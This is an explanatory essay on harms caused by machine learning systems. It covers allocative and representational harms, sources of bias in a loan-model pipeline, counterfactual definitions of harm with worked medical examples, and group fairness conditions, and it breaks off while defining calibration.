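# Harms from machine learning systems: formal definitions, technical remedies and their limits

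## What kinds of harm do machine learning systems cause, and where do they arise?

Machine learning software uses rules that an algorithm has worked out from recorded examples, rather than rules a programmer wrote by hand. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use it to sort people, and it also answers people's questions and requests through search engines, voice assistants and chatbots. Its failures often harm some people more than others. Speech recognition systems make more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, an image service tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas, and a state attorney general accused a student lender of using models that put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Researchers describe all of these as harms, but they differ in kind and origin, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

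### A loan model and its vocabulary

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a hypothetical lender to explain how a machine learning system is built. The lender's team first collects records of past loan applicants. The features are the facts it records about each person, such as income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards. The label is the outcome it wants to predict, here whether the person paid back an earlier loan. Out of 1,000 records, the team might use 600 as training data, from which the algorithm builds the model, and 100 as validation data for choosing between candidate models. It leaves the remaining 300 untouched until the end, as test data. During training, the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make an objective function, which measures the gap between predictions and labels, as small as it can.

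For each new applicant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, which the lender can read as an estimate of the chance of repayment. Someone must then choose a threshold, say 0.8, and lend to the people who score above it. Raising the threshold means fewer loans to people who will not repay (false positives, if "positive" means a prediction of repayment) but more refusals of people who would have repaid (false negatives). As Suresh and Guttag point out, applicants may worry more about wrongful refusals and lenders more about bad loans. The data cannot determine how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one bad loan.

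Anti-discrimination law restricts the use of characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, which the literature calls protected attributes. Even after the column for race is deleted from a dataset, other features, called proxies, can reveal it. The term "proxy" also covers any measured quantity that stands in for something that can't be measured directly, as a credit score does for creditworthiness.

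The two senses overlap in a real case. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting models. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company had failed to mitigate the risk of disparate harm to non-white and non-citizen consumers. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers who analysed the settlement, identify the disputed feature as a "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges. The rate serves as a proxy for an applicant's own reliability, but it describes other people, and it can also carry information about race because colleges differ in the racial make-up of their students. The lender's process had three stages, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement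 with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), and "knockout rules" rejected some applicants before the later stages considered anything else about them. These are allegations that the company settled, which establishes less than a court's finding would.

Developers build a language model by the same method with different data. The training data is text, the features are the words so far, the label is the next word, and the output is a score for every word the model might produce. The model produces a letter, a translation or an answer by repeating this prediction word by word. Developers then train the large language models behind chatbots further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Whereas a loan model does one job for one lender, a language model may draft the refusal letter, translate it and, if somebody asks, rank the applicants as well, so it can do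 harm in more ways.

### Two kinds of harm, and then five

In machine learning, "bias" used to be a narrow statistical term for an error in estimation or a sample that over- or under-represents part of a population. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach proposed a vocabulary for harms to people, which Crawford presented in a keynote at the field's main research conference. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her as saying that an allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her example was a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system helps to keep a social group in a lower position because of who its members are, even if it withholds nothing from them. Her examples included software that tagged Black people as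 gorillas and software that assumes East Asian people are blinking when they smile.

Taken literally, the definition of allocative harm covers every loan decision, since each one grants or withholds a resource. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) narrows it to cases where a system allocates resources or opportunities *unfairly* to different social groups. The term has had that sense since, so its definition depends on a theory of fair allocation, of which there are several. The paper's definition of representational harm is wider than Crawford's and includes systems that show a group in a less favourable light, demean it, or fail to recognise that it exists.

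Representational harm doesn't directly deny anyone a loan, but one reason to give it its own category is that it leads to losses later. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that searches for names more common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest", and an employer who looks up a job applicant may see one. Crawford accepted this reason but thought it insufficient, because associating Black people with crime also does damage outside hiring decisions. Blodgett and colleagues agree and give a reason from sociolinguistics. Societies use language to label and rank groups, and beliefs about a way of speaking easily become beliefs about the speakers.

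A survey of 146 papers on "bias" in language technology found 30 that cited allocative harm as part of their motivation, but only four that proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. About one paper in six named both a representational harm and a more distant allocative one, usually that stereotypes in a model would distort the filtering of résumés. Many of these papers justified their work by the imagined effect on hiring without measuring it.

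Researchers went on to describe harms that were neither representational nor allocative. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) sorts the harms found in 172 papers and frameworks into five groups. One is representational harm, such as an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returned Black women. The paper divides allocative harm into lost opportunities, such as when some people never see a housing advertisement because advertisers target it by race, and economic losses, such as higher prices for the same product. In the loan example, a wrongful refusal is a lost opportunity and an unjustified interest rate is an economic loss.

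Quality-of-service harm, the third group, occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others. The standard example is automatic speech recognition, where one study found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Nobody has refused these speakers anything, but some of them told researchers that they change how they talk to be understood, an effort other users do not have to make.

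Interpersonal harm covers damage to relations between people and to a person's sense of control, including loss of privacy, harassment and abuse. In one case, a woman had left a controlling partner, but he kept turning up where she was. One day her car's air conditioning went off while she was driving, and after calling customer support she found that a second person was connected to the car's app. Societal harm is damage to something larger than any individual or pair, such as public knowledge, culture, political institutions or the environment. Shelby and colleagues cite recommender systems that spread misinformation. They also cite a person who saw mostly Black men in an image search for "thug" and said that it hurt the whole Black community.

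That last example could equally be classed as a representational harm. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they coded more than one type of harm in about 80 per cent of the papers. If a speech recogniser that scores video job applications mishears a candidate, it can cause both a quality-of-service harm and an allocative harm. Large language models make such combinations common. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace several harms to training text that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. People who write in a non-standard dialect get worse results in translation and question answering. They may also get condescending replies, and models that assist with hiring can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to them.

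The five groups are a good list of harms to look for, but not a measurement of which harms matter most. The first three are prominent partly because Shelby and colleagues used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms and deliberately kept to established names. Those three groups together contain 35 distinct descriptions of harm, compared with 66 for interpersonal harm and 68 for societal harm, though these counts do not show how often each harm happens. The review covers academic work, mostly from a Western point of view, and its coding ended in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared.

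### The pipeline and its seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag describe model development as a series of steps, each written as a function. This helps engineers see where to intervene, which a list of harms does not show. Let *X* and *Y* be the constructs the team would ideally like to know, such as a person's real financial situation and whether that person would repay a loan. No database contains these constructs, so the team relies on proxies, *X′* and *Y′*, measured for a sample of people. The ideal function would map *X* to *Y*, but the algorithm learns a function from *X′* to *Y′*. Any step in the process can make the two functions differ.

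| Step | What it does | In the loan model | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | *X* and *Y* exist in the world | People's real finances and reliability | Historical bias |
| *s* | Draws a development sample from the target population | Records of past borrowers | Representation bias |
| *r* | Measures features: *X* becomes *X′* | A credit score, a college's default rate | Measurement bias |
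| *t* | Measures labels: *Y* becomes *Y′* | "Repaid" or "defaulted" on file | Measurement bias |
| *f* | Maps *X′* to *Y′* | The model that produces the score | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
| *k* | Computes a measure of quality | Accuracy on the 300 test records | Evaluation bias |
| *h* | Turns a score and its circumstances into a decision | A loan officer lends or refuses | Deployment bias |

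The notation is useful because it shows which repairs cannot work. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women than in men. Suspecting that the records contain too few women who had heart attacks, the researcher adds more such records and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. In the second, a colleague trains a model to select laboratory technicians from their résumés, using ratings by human assessors as labels, and finds that it rates far fewer women than men as suitable. The colleague also adds many more records of women, but the model's results do not change.

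In the notation, both of them changed *s*. That was right for the heart attack detector, which had too few examples. The fault in the hiring model is in *t*, because the assessors' ratings are a distorted measurement of suitability, and every record added to the training data is distorted in the same way.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women are truly suitable, and the assessors never approve an unsuitable person, but they approve 90 per cent of the suitable men and only 60 per cent of the suitable women. The labels will then show 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women as suitable. Increasing the number of women in the data from 200 to 20,000 would make the 30 per cent estimate more precise, but would not correct it to the true 50 per cent. If the same assessors rated the people in the test data, testing will not reveal the problem either, because a model that reproduces their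 judgements will look accurate.

The researcher's repair in the heart attack example works only if the hospital's doctors recognised heart attacks in women. Suresh and Guttag note that a repair to *s* assumes that *r* and *t* are already acceptable, and they warn that being "diagnosed with" a condition is a poor proxy for having it when doctors underdiagnose some groups. If the doctors had missed women's heart attacks, the hospital's records would list those women as healthy. More records would then train the model to repeat the mistake, and the measured rate of missed cases would be lower than the real one.

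The other sources of harm need different remedies. Historical bias is present even when the team has sampled and measured perfectly, because the world the data describes is the result of past injustice. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, lists of numbers that algorithms derive from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. In these, "nurse" lies close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Collecting more of the same text reproduces the pattern. A team can deliberately over- or under-sample so that the data no longer mirrors the world, but then it has to decide what the data should look like instead. Crawford asked in the 2017 keynote whose idea of neutrality would govern such corrections, a question that cannot be settled with statistics.

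Representation bias is the most familiar of the seven. Researchers use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images, as if it covered all natural images. Roughly 45 per cent of its images come from the United States, 2.1 per cent from India and 1 per cent from China, and a classifier trained on it was markedly worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India or Pakistan. Although better sampling is the obvious remedy, even a perfect sample can contain little data on a small group, such as pregnant women in a study of adults aged 18 to 40. In lending, a lender learns who repays only from the people it lent to, so it has the least data on the kinds of applicant it used to turn away.

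The remedy for measurement bias is a better proxy or a better way of labelling. Developers of risk scores for criminal defendants have used arrests as a proxy for crimes, but the same conduct leads to more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. Adding more arrest records would not correct this. COMPAS, a score of this type used in American courts, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

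Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for which the same input means different things. Researchers studying tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired community members to interpret them, and learned that some phrases that looked like threats were lines from a local rapper. General-purpose language tools lacked this context. The remedy is to let the model *f* differ between groups, or to transform the data so that one *f* fits them all. Keeping group membership out of the prediction, a common precaution, is unlikely to help. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, from the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source software package for assessing and reducing unfairness, says that it may sometimes be better to include such attributes.

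Learning bias comes from what the algorithm optimises. Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data, also reduces the influence of rare examples, and accuracy falls most for under-represented groups. Compressing a model to run on smaller machines can have a similar effect. The remedy is to change the objective or the training process. More balanced sampling may also help, so the sources are less separate in practice than in the table.

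Evaluation bias can hide all of the problems above. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 per cent of the images in one common benchmark for facial analysis and 4.4 per cent in another, so a product could fail badly on dark-skinned women and still have a good average score. Evaluators can report results for smaller groups or replace the test data.

Deployment bias, the last of the seven, arises in *h*, where engineers have the least control. Courts, for example, have used scores designed only to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. Clearer displays of uncertainty or more interpretable models might help the people who read the scores, but they cannot make a judge or a loan officer use a score as its designers intended. Because these decisions are recorded and later used as data, an error in *h* can also become an error in the data.

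Suresh and Guttag decline to publish a checklist that matches each bias with a fix, to avoid suggesting that a complete set of fixes exists. This decision is justified because their scheme is better at ruling out fixes that act on the wrong step than at identifying which of the remaining fixes will be enough.

### Causes of harm and the meaning of harm

Suresh and Guttag's scheme describes causes in detail but does not define harm. They take the notion from Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, and parts of their argument depend on it. Historical bias, for example, is present if an accurate model of the world "produces harmful outcomes", so identifying it in a dataset requires knowing which outcomes are harmful. Evaluation raises the same difficulty. In predictive policing, officers may want as few missed offenders as possible while residents want as few false accusations as possible, and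 the choice of *k* favours one preference over the other. Some harms also occur without a fault in the pipeline. The app that let a man interfere with his former partner's car may have worked exactly as its makers intended.

Fairlearn's maintainers define unfairness by its impact on people rather than by its causes or the intentions behind it. They argue that social prejudice, sparse data and technical faults are hard to tell apart and often make one another worse. They also avoid using the word "bias" to describe what their software does. The advantage of their definition is that a person who gets worse service has a complaint whatever the reason. But the complaint alone does not tell the engineer which step to change, so an approach based on causes is needed as well.

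Many papers study bias without saying what is bad about it. Of the 146 papers Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 16 per cent gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32 per cent had no apparent moral motivation, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. As a result, papers on the same task used "bias" to mean different things, and their results were hard to compare. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

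Those questions are hard to answer even for a single loan. Suppose the lender has fixed all seven faults, and the model correctly predicts that an applicant would default, so the lender refuses the loan. The data and the model are consistent with saying either that the refusal harmed the applicant, who wanted the money, or that it spared them a debt they could not have repaid.

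## When does a decision harm a particular person?

One way to settle the case of the refused loan is to ask what would have happened if the lender had approved it. Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened under different circumstances a counterfactual. The most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, says that an act harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. On this account, the refusal benefited the applicant if she would have defaulted and ended up worse off, but harmed her if she would have repaid the loan and done well out of it, however accurate the lender's scores are on average.

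The account has well-known counterexamples, and in 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley proposed giving up the notion of harm altogether. Since then, computer scientists have tried to repair the account with the mathematics of causation. They would need this mathematics even without the counterexamples, because the account compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no dataset records.

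### How a causal model yields a counterfactual

A structural causal model has one equation for each observed variable, specifying how its causes determine its value. Some of these causes are hidden "noise" variables, which represent everything about a person that nobody has measured. Once the noise variables have values, the equations determine all the observed variables, so the model's only randomness comes from the probabilities of the noise values.

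Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with an invented disease that kills half of the people who have it if they go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, whose disease runs its usual course. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. In the model, each patient has three hidden traits that occur independently of one another. Half of all patients are robust, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. The equation for recovery then has three cases:

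- without treatment, a patient recovers if she is robust;
- with treatment 1, she recovers if she is robust or not resistant;
- with treatment 2, she recovers if she is not allergic.

To predict the effect of an intervention, we set the treatment to a fixed value, as if a doctor had assigned it without looking at the patient, and average over the hidden traits. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are both resistant and not robust, who make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of the total. Treatment 2 fails in the 20 per cent who are allergic. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, and a clinical trial would find no difference between them.

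Computing a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died. First, we use what happened to narrow down her hidden traits. She must have been allergic, and there is still an even chance that she was robust. Next, we change the treatment in the equations to "none" and leave her traits alone. Finally, we work out the result: she would have recovered with probability one half. For a patient who died after treatment 1, the same steps show that she can't have been robust, so she would have died without treatment too.

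### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues turn this comparison into a number. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *U* the person's utility, a measure of how well off she is. Let *a*₀ be the default action, with which one compares the decision, and *y*₀ an outcome that it might have had. The harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*₀ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*₀) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

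The sum runs over all values of *y*₀. P is the probability that the default action would have led to *y*₀, given what actually happened. We calculate it with the three steps above. The "max" discards every case in which the default would have left the person no better off. Benefit, *b*, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment, the harm to the patient who died after treatment 2 is 0.5. Before treatment, nobody knows whether she will be one of the 20 per cent who die, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The following table sorts 100 patients by what happens to them and what would have happened without treatment.

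| Without treatment → with treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers → recovers | 50 | 40 |
| Dies → recovers (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Recovers → dies (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies → dies | 20 | 10 |

Expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, and expected harm is 0 and 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, which is also the gain in the recovery rate over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

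E[*U* | *a*, *x*] − E[*U* | *a*₀, *x*] = E[*b* | *a*, *x*] − E[*h* | *a*, *x*]

In the proof, the action brings each possible patient a gain, a loss or no change, and benefit adds up the gains while harm adds up the losses. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace *U* with a harm-penalised utility, *V* = *U* − λ*h*, where the weight λ expresses aversion to harm. A system with this objective accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit.

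With any λ above zero, the system chooses treatment 1, and the overall recovery rate is no lower. In other cases, the penalty can increase deaths. If treatment 2 cured 85 per cent of patients and killed 15 per cent, its expected harm would be 0.075, and a system with λ above about 0.67 would still choose treatment 1, resulting in five more deaths per hundred patients.

Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another invented case, an AI assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the stake by up to twenty, cancel the investment, or make an extra trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the extra trade, whatever weight it gives to variance, because its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from those the market causes. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if λ is above about 12, and multiplies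 the stake by twenty if λ is lower.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. They measured utility as the improvement in symptoms and took a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the recommended dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2 per cent of the average effect halved the expected harm, and losing 2 per cent of the effect removed 90 per cent of the harm.

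These percentages make the result look better than it is, because the harm involved is very small. The parameters printed in the paper imply an expected harm at 19.3 mg of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points, which is why λ has to be so large to change the dose. "Harm" here also means only that symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The calculation leaves out side effects, the usual reason for keeping a dose low.

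### Pre-emption

In Bradley's best-known counterexample, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems absurd. Cases like this, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced, are called pre-emption and were already a problem for theories of causation.

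*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses Halpern's earlier solution for causation. His test is whether the outcome would have been different without the event, but other facts can be held as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Their definition of harm has two conditions. The person's utility must be below a default utility, the standard level for that situation, and the act, rather than some alternative, must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. They call the harm strict if the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

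Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The crash is eight seconds away, and the driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The software steers into a safety fence, injuring him. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since the collision would have been worse. Bob says that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The answer therefore depends on the list of options and on Bob's driving skills, and the definition doesn't determine either.

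Richens and colleagues instead handle pre-emption by computing harm along selected causal paths. If a thief robs Bob just before another thief would have, then on their account the first thief has directly harmed Bob, regardless of how the robbery affects what the other thief does. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers who are free to choose the paths can tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way to choose them.

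The reply is that no single rule could work. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, a bystander shoots a captive because nothing else can spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels, yet most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the bystander did not harm the captive. The reply seems right to me, but the objection still stands, because the modeller must know the moral verdict before choosing the path.

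Holding facts fixed gives the right answer for Batman but a doubtful one in an example from Richens and colleagues. An officer decides not to swim out to one of his soldiers, who is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. Because the officer stays, the first sharpshooter does not shoot. If we hold that fixed and suppose the officer swims out, neither sharpshooter shoots and the soldier lives. The officer therefore harmed him, on Beckers and colleagues' definition.

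### Failing to benefit, and the choice of a default

Bradley's other serious problem concerns gifts. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. Both definitions avoid the verdict of harm by using a default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to keep the clubs. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is the utility Robin has without them. Both also allow the default to change with the situation. A shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer. A diner who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

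The definitions can give different results when someone else harms the person. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know about the plan, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. Under a definition that uses a default utility, Eve harmed Bob only if the default is higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed him too, since he would have been better off with her clubs. A definition that uses a default action avoids this result, because Alice's default action is to keep her clubs.

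They also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare an act with every alternative in the model. Of 100 patients who receive treatment 1, 16 die who would have lived with treatment 2. Of 100 who receive treatment 2, 16 die who would have lived with treatment 1 or no treatment. If survival is the default utility, both treatments harm the same number of people. A modeller can avoid this result by leaving treatment 2 off the list of options, but the list then serves the same purpose as a default action.

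Beckers and colleagues also have a good counterexample to the use of default actions. A doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, like the control group in a trial, and doesn't imply moral approval. To measure what the medicine did to the patient, we should compare it with no medicine.

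This answer works, but it defines harm relative to a baseline that someone has to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan is worth 10 to an applicant who repays and −20 to one who does not, that a refusal is worth 0, and that 80 per cent of similar applicants would repay. If lending is the default action, a refusal has an expected harm of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and an expected benefit of 0.2 × 20 = 4. If refusing is the default action, a refusal does no harm, because the formula compares it with itself. A lender and an applicant who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about whether the refusal was harmful, if they choose different default actions.

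### What data can reveal about harm

Richens and colleagues could calculate harms of 0 and 0.1 because they wrote the equations themselves. A researcher with trial data would know only that 80 per cent recover with either treatment and 50 per cent without. Those figures are consistent with any expected harm between 0 and 0.2. The value of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are unrelated. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0.

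Measuring the share of patients a treatment harms is what statisticians call an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine the answer. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, so a trial shows how many recover under each option but not whether they are the same people. Still, the share harmed cannot exceed the share who recover untreated or the share who fail to recover when treated, whichever is smaller. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives sharp bounds (the narrowest the available information allows) on the fraction of people whom a treatment affects negatively, along with methods for estimating the bounds from samples.

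Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". In their example, 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without, so the share of patients harmed by treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 21 per cent. The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had shown that such ranges can shrink when researchers add records of what patients choose for themselves. Adding one set of records, for women, gives a harm of exactly 0, while adding another, for men, gives a harm of exactly 21 per cent and a benefit of 49 per cent.

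Dawid and Senn then suppose that a doctor, following "first, do no harm", treats only when the benefit is more than three times the harm. The doctor would leave the men untreated, because the benefit is 49 per cent and three times the harm is 63 per cent. Their recovery rate would then be 21 per cent instead of 49. A rule that maximises recoveries never gives a lower recovery rate than a rule that uses the same information to avoid harm, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call it ethical to give up those recoveries.

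In the men's records in their example, those who want the treatment never recover without it, and those who do not want it never recover with it. A doctor who asked each man what he wanted, and did that, would see 70 per cent of them recover. Finding out more about the patient helps more than any weighting of unknown harms. Dawid and Senn also doubt that trial participants and patients in ordinary records are ever similar enough to combine in this way. A companion paper by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud draws the same contrast between utilities that depend only on what happens and utilities that also depend on what would have happened.

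Richens and colleagues accept that the true equations are often unknown, and suggest using the upper bound on harm in the formula instead of harm itself. This guarantees that a system never exceeds the chosen ratio of harm to benefit. But the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so the method no longer distinguishes between them. With λ above 1.5 it would recommend no treatment, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die than if they had all received the treatment that harms nobody.

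The same difficulty limits the paper's most ambitious theorem. An objective is factual if it can be evaluated from actions and observed outcomes alone, as in standard machine learning. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that for every factual objective, some change in the environment makes it favour needlessly harmful actions. The proof uses environments that produce identical outcome statistics and differ only in who would have recovered otherwise. A system with a harm penalty would need to know which of these environments it was in, and it could not learn this from outcome data.

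A separate objection is that weighing harm this way is irrational. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that it can lead someone to prefer Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death to a version with a one-in-seven chance. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a bail hearing in response. About 83 per cent of defendants avoid rearrest if the judge releases them, and about 86 per cent if the judge imposes cash bail. If a defendant's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge who gives the rearrests that bail causes twice as much weight as those it prevents will release the defendant, and many people would find that reasonable.

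Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that they range over everything that could have happened and not only over what did. This answers the charge of incoherence but does not help with measurement. Data can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning that it scores each possible outcome separately and adds up the scores. A penalty for leaving someone worse off than she would have been is not additive, because it depends on the two outcomes together.

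In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) also apply the definition to AI systems' own expectations. They assume that a system acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They show that an observer who sees only the system's behaviour can bound the harm that the model implies for a given decision. The observer learns much less about counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with herself under another group membership. The results are theorems with small worked examples, and the paper does not measure harm from any deployed system.

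### Harms and wrongs

All of these definitions treat harm as a loss relative to a baseline, and such a loss need not be unjust. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes this distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment, meaning a morally indefensible act or omission. If a company has good reason to cut jobs and its software justifiably selects an employee, the employee is harmed but not wronged. A hiring algorithm that rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group wrongs her even if she has a better offer and would never have taken the job.

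Diberardino and colleagues argue that research on algorithms mostly conflates harms with wrongs, and so overlooks harmless wrongs and wrongless harms and understates what companies owe to the people they treat unjustly. They advise developers not to build a system if they can foresee that it will wrong people, and otherwise to reduce the harms they can foresee. That rule is only as clear as the idea of a wrong, which Diberardino and colleagues leave to context and to consultation with the people affected.

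The distinction is harder to maintain in the formal definitions than it looks. The shop assistant harms the customer because the assistant owes someone golf clubs, while Batman owes no one golf clubs and so does not harm Robin. The choice of default in such cases depends on a judgement about duty, and whether there was harm depends on the default. Allocative harm mixes the two ideas openly, since it requires that a system withhold something *unfairly*. The formula cannot determine whether the withholding was unfair. With lending as the default, the expected harm to the refused applicant is 8 whether the lender turned her down because of her income or because of her race.

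## What makes an allocation unfair between groups?

A single loan refusal rarely shows whether race played a part. The evidence usually comes from comparing how many Black and white applicants a lender refuses, how often it misjudges people in each group, and how many borrowers in each group repay. Researchers have turned such comparisons into formal conditions for a fair system. Each condition sounds reasonable, but a system can rarely satisfy all of them, and each allows some arrangements that look plainly unfair.

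### Conditions on groups

In the formulas below, *G* is an applicant's group, either A or B. *Y* is 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not, *S* is the score, and *D* is 1 if the lender grants the loan. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is the share of group A that gets a loan.

Demographic parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each group:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)

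Demographic parity is attractive because it ignores past records of who repaid, which may reflect earlier discrimination. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. It forces errors when base rates really differ. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 20 of 100 in group B. A lender who knew exactly who would repay, but had to give each group 35 loans, would refuse 15 good borrowers in A and lend to 15 people in B who would default. At any other common lending rate, the errors in the two groups would still add up to at least 30. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the general result that when base rates differ, demographic parity forces a large error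 on at least one group.

Equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016, compares only the people who would repay:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

A borrower who would repay then has the same chance of a loan in either group. But a lender could meet this condition while pushing loans on people in one group who cannot repay them. Equalised odds, from the same paper, prevents this disparity by also requiring equal false positive rates, which means the same equation must hold with *Y* = 0.

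Both conditions depend on an accurate record of *Y*. In the earlier hiring example, a model that perfectly copied the assessors' distorted ratings would satisfy equalised odds on the recorded labels and still pass over four in ten suitable women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that a group's false positive rate can also fall for reasons that do not help the group. Suppose a court detains 20 of the 100 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. Prosecutors then start charging Black people with minor drug offences, and the court releases all 100 of the new defendants, none of whom would have reoffended. The false positive rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, although Black residents are worse off.

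Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. It requires that, for every value *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B)

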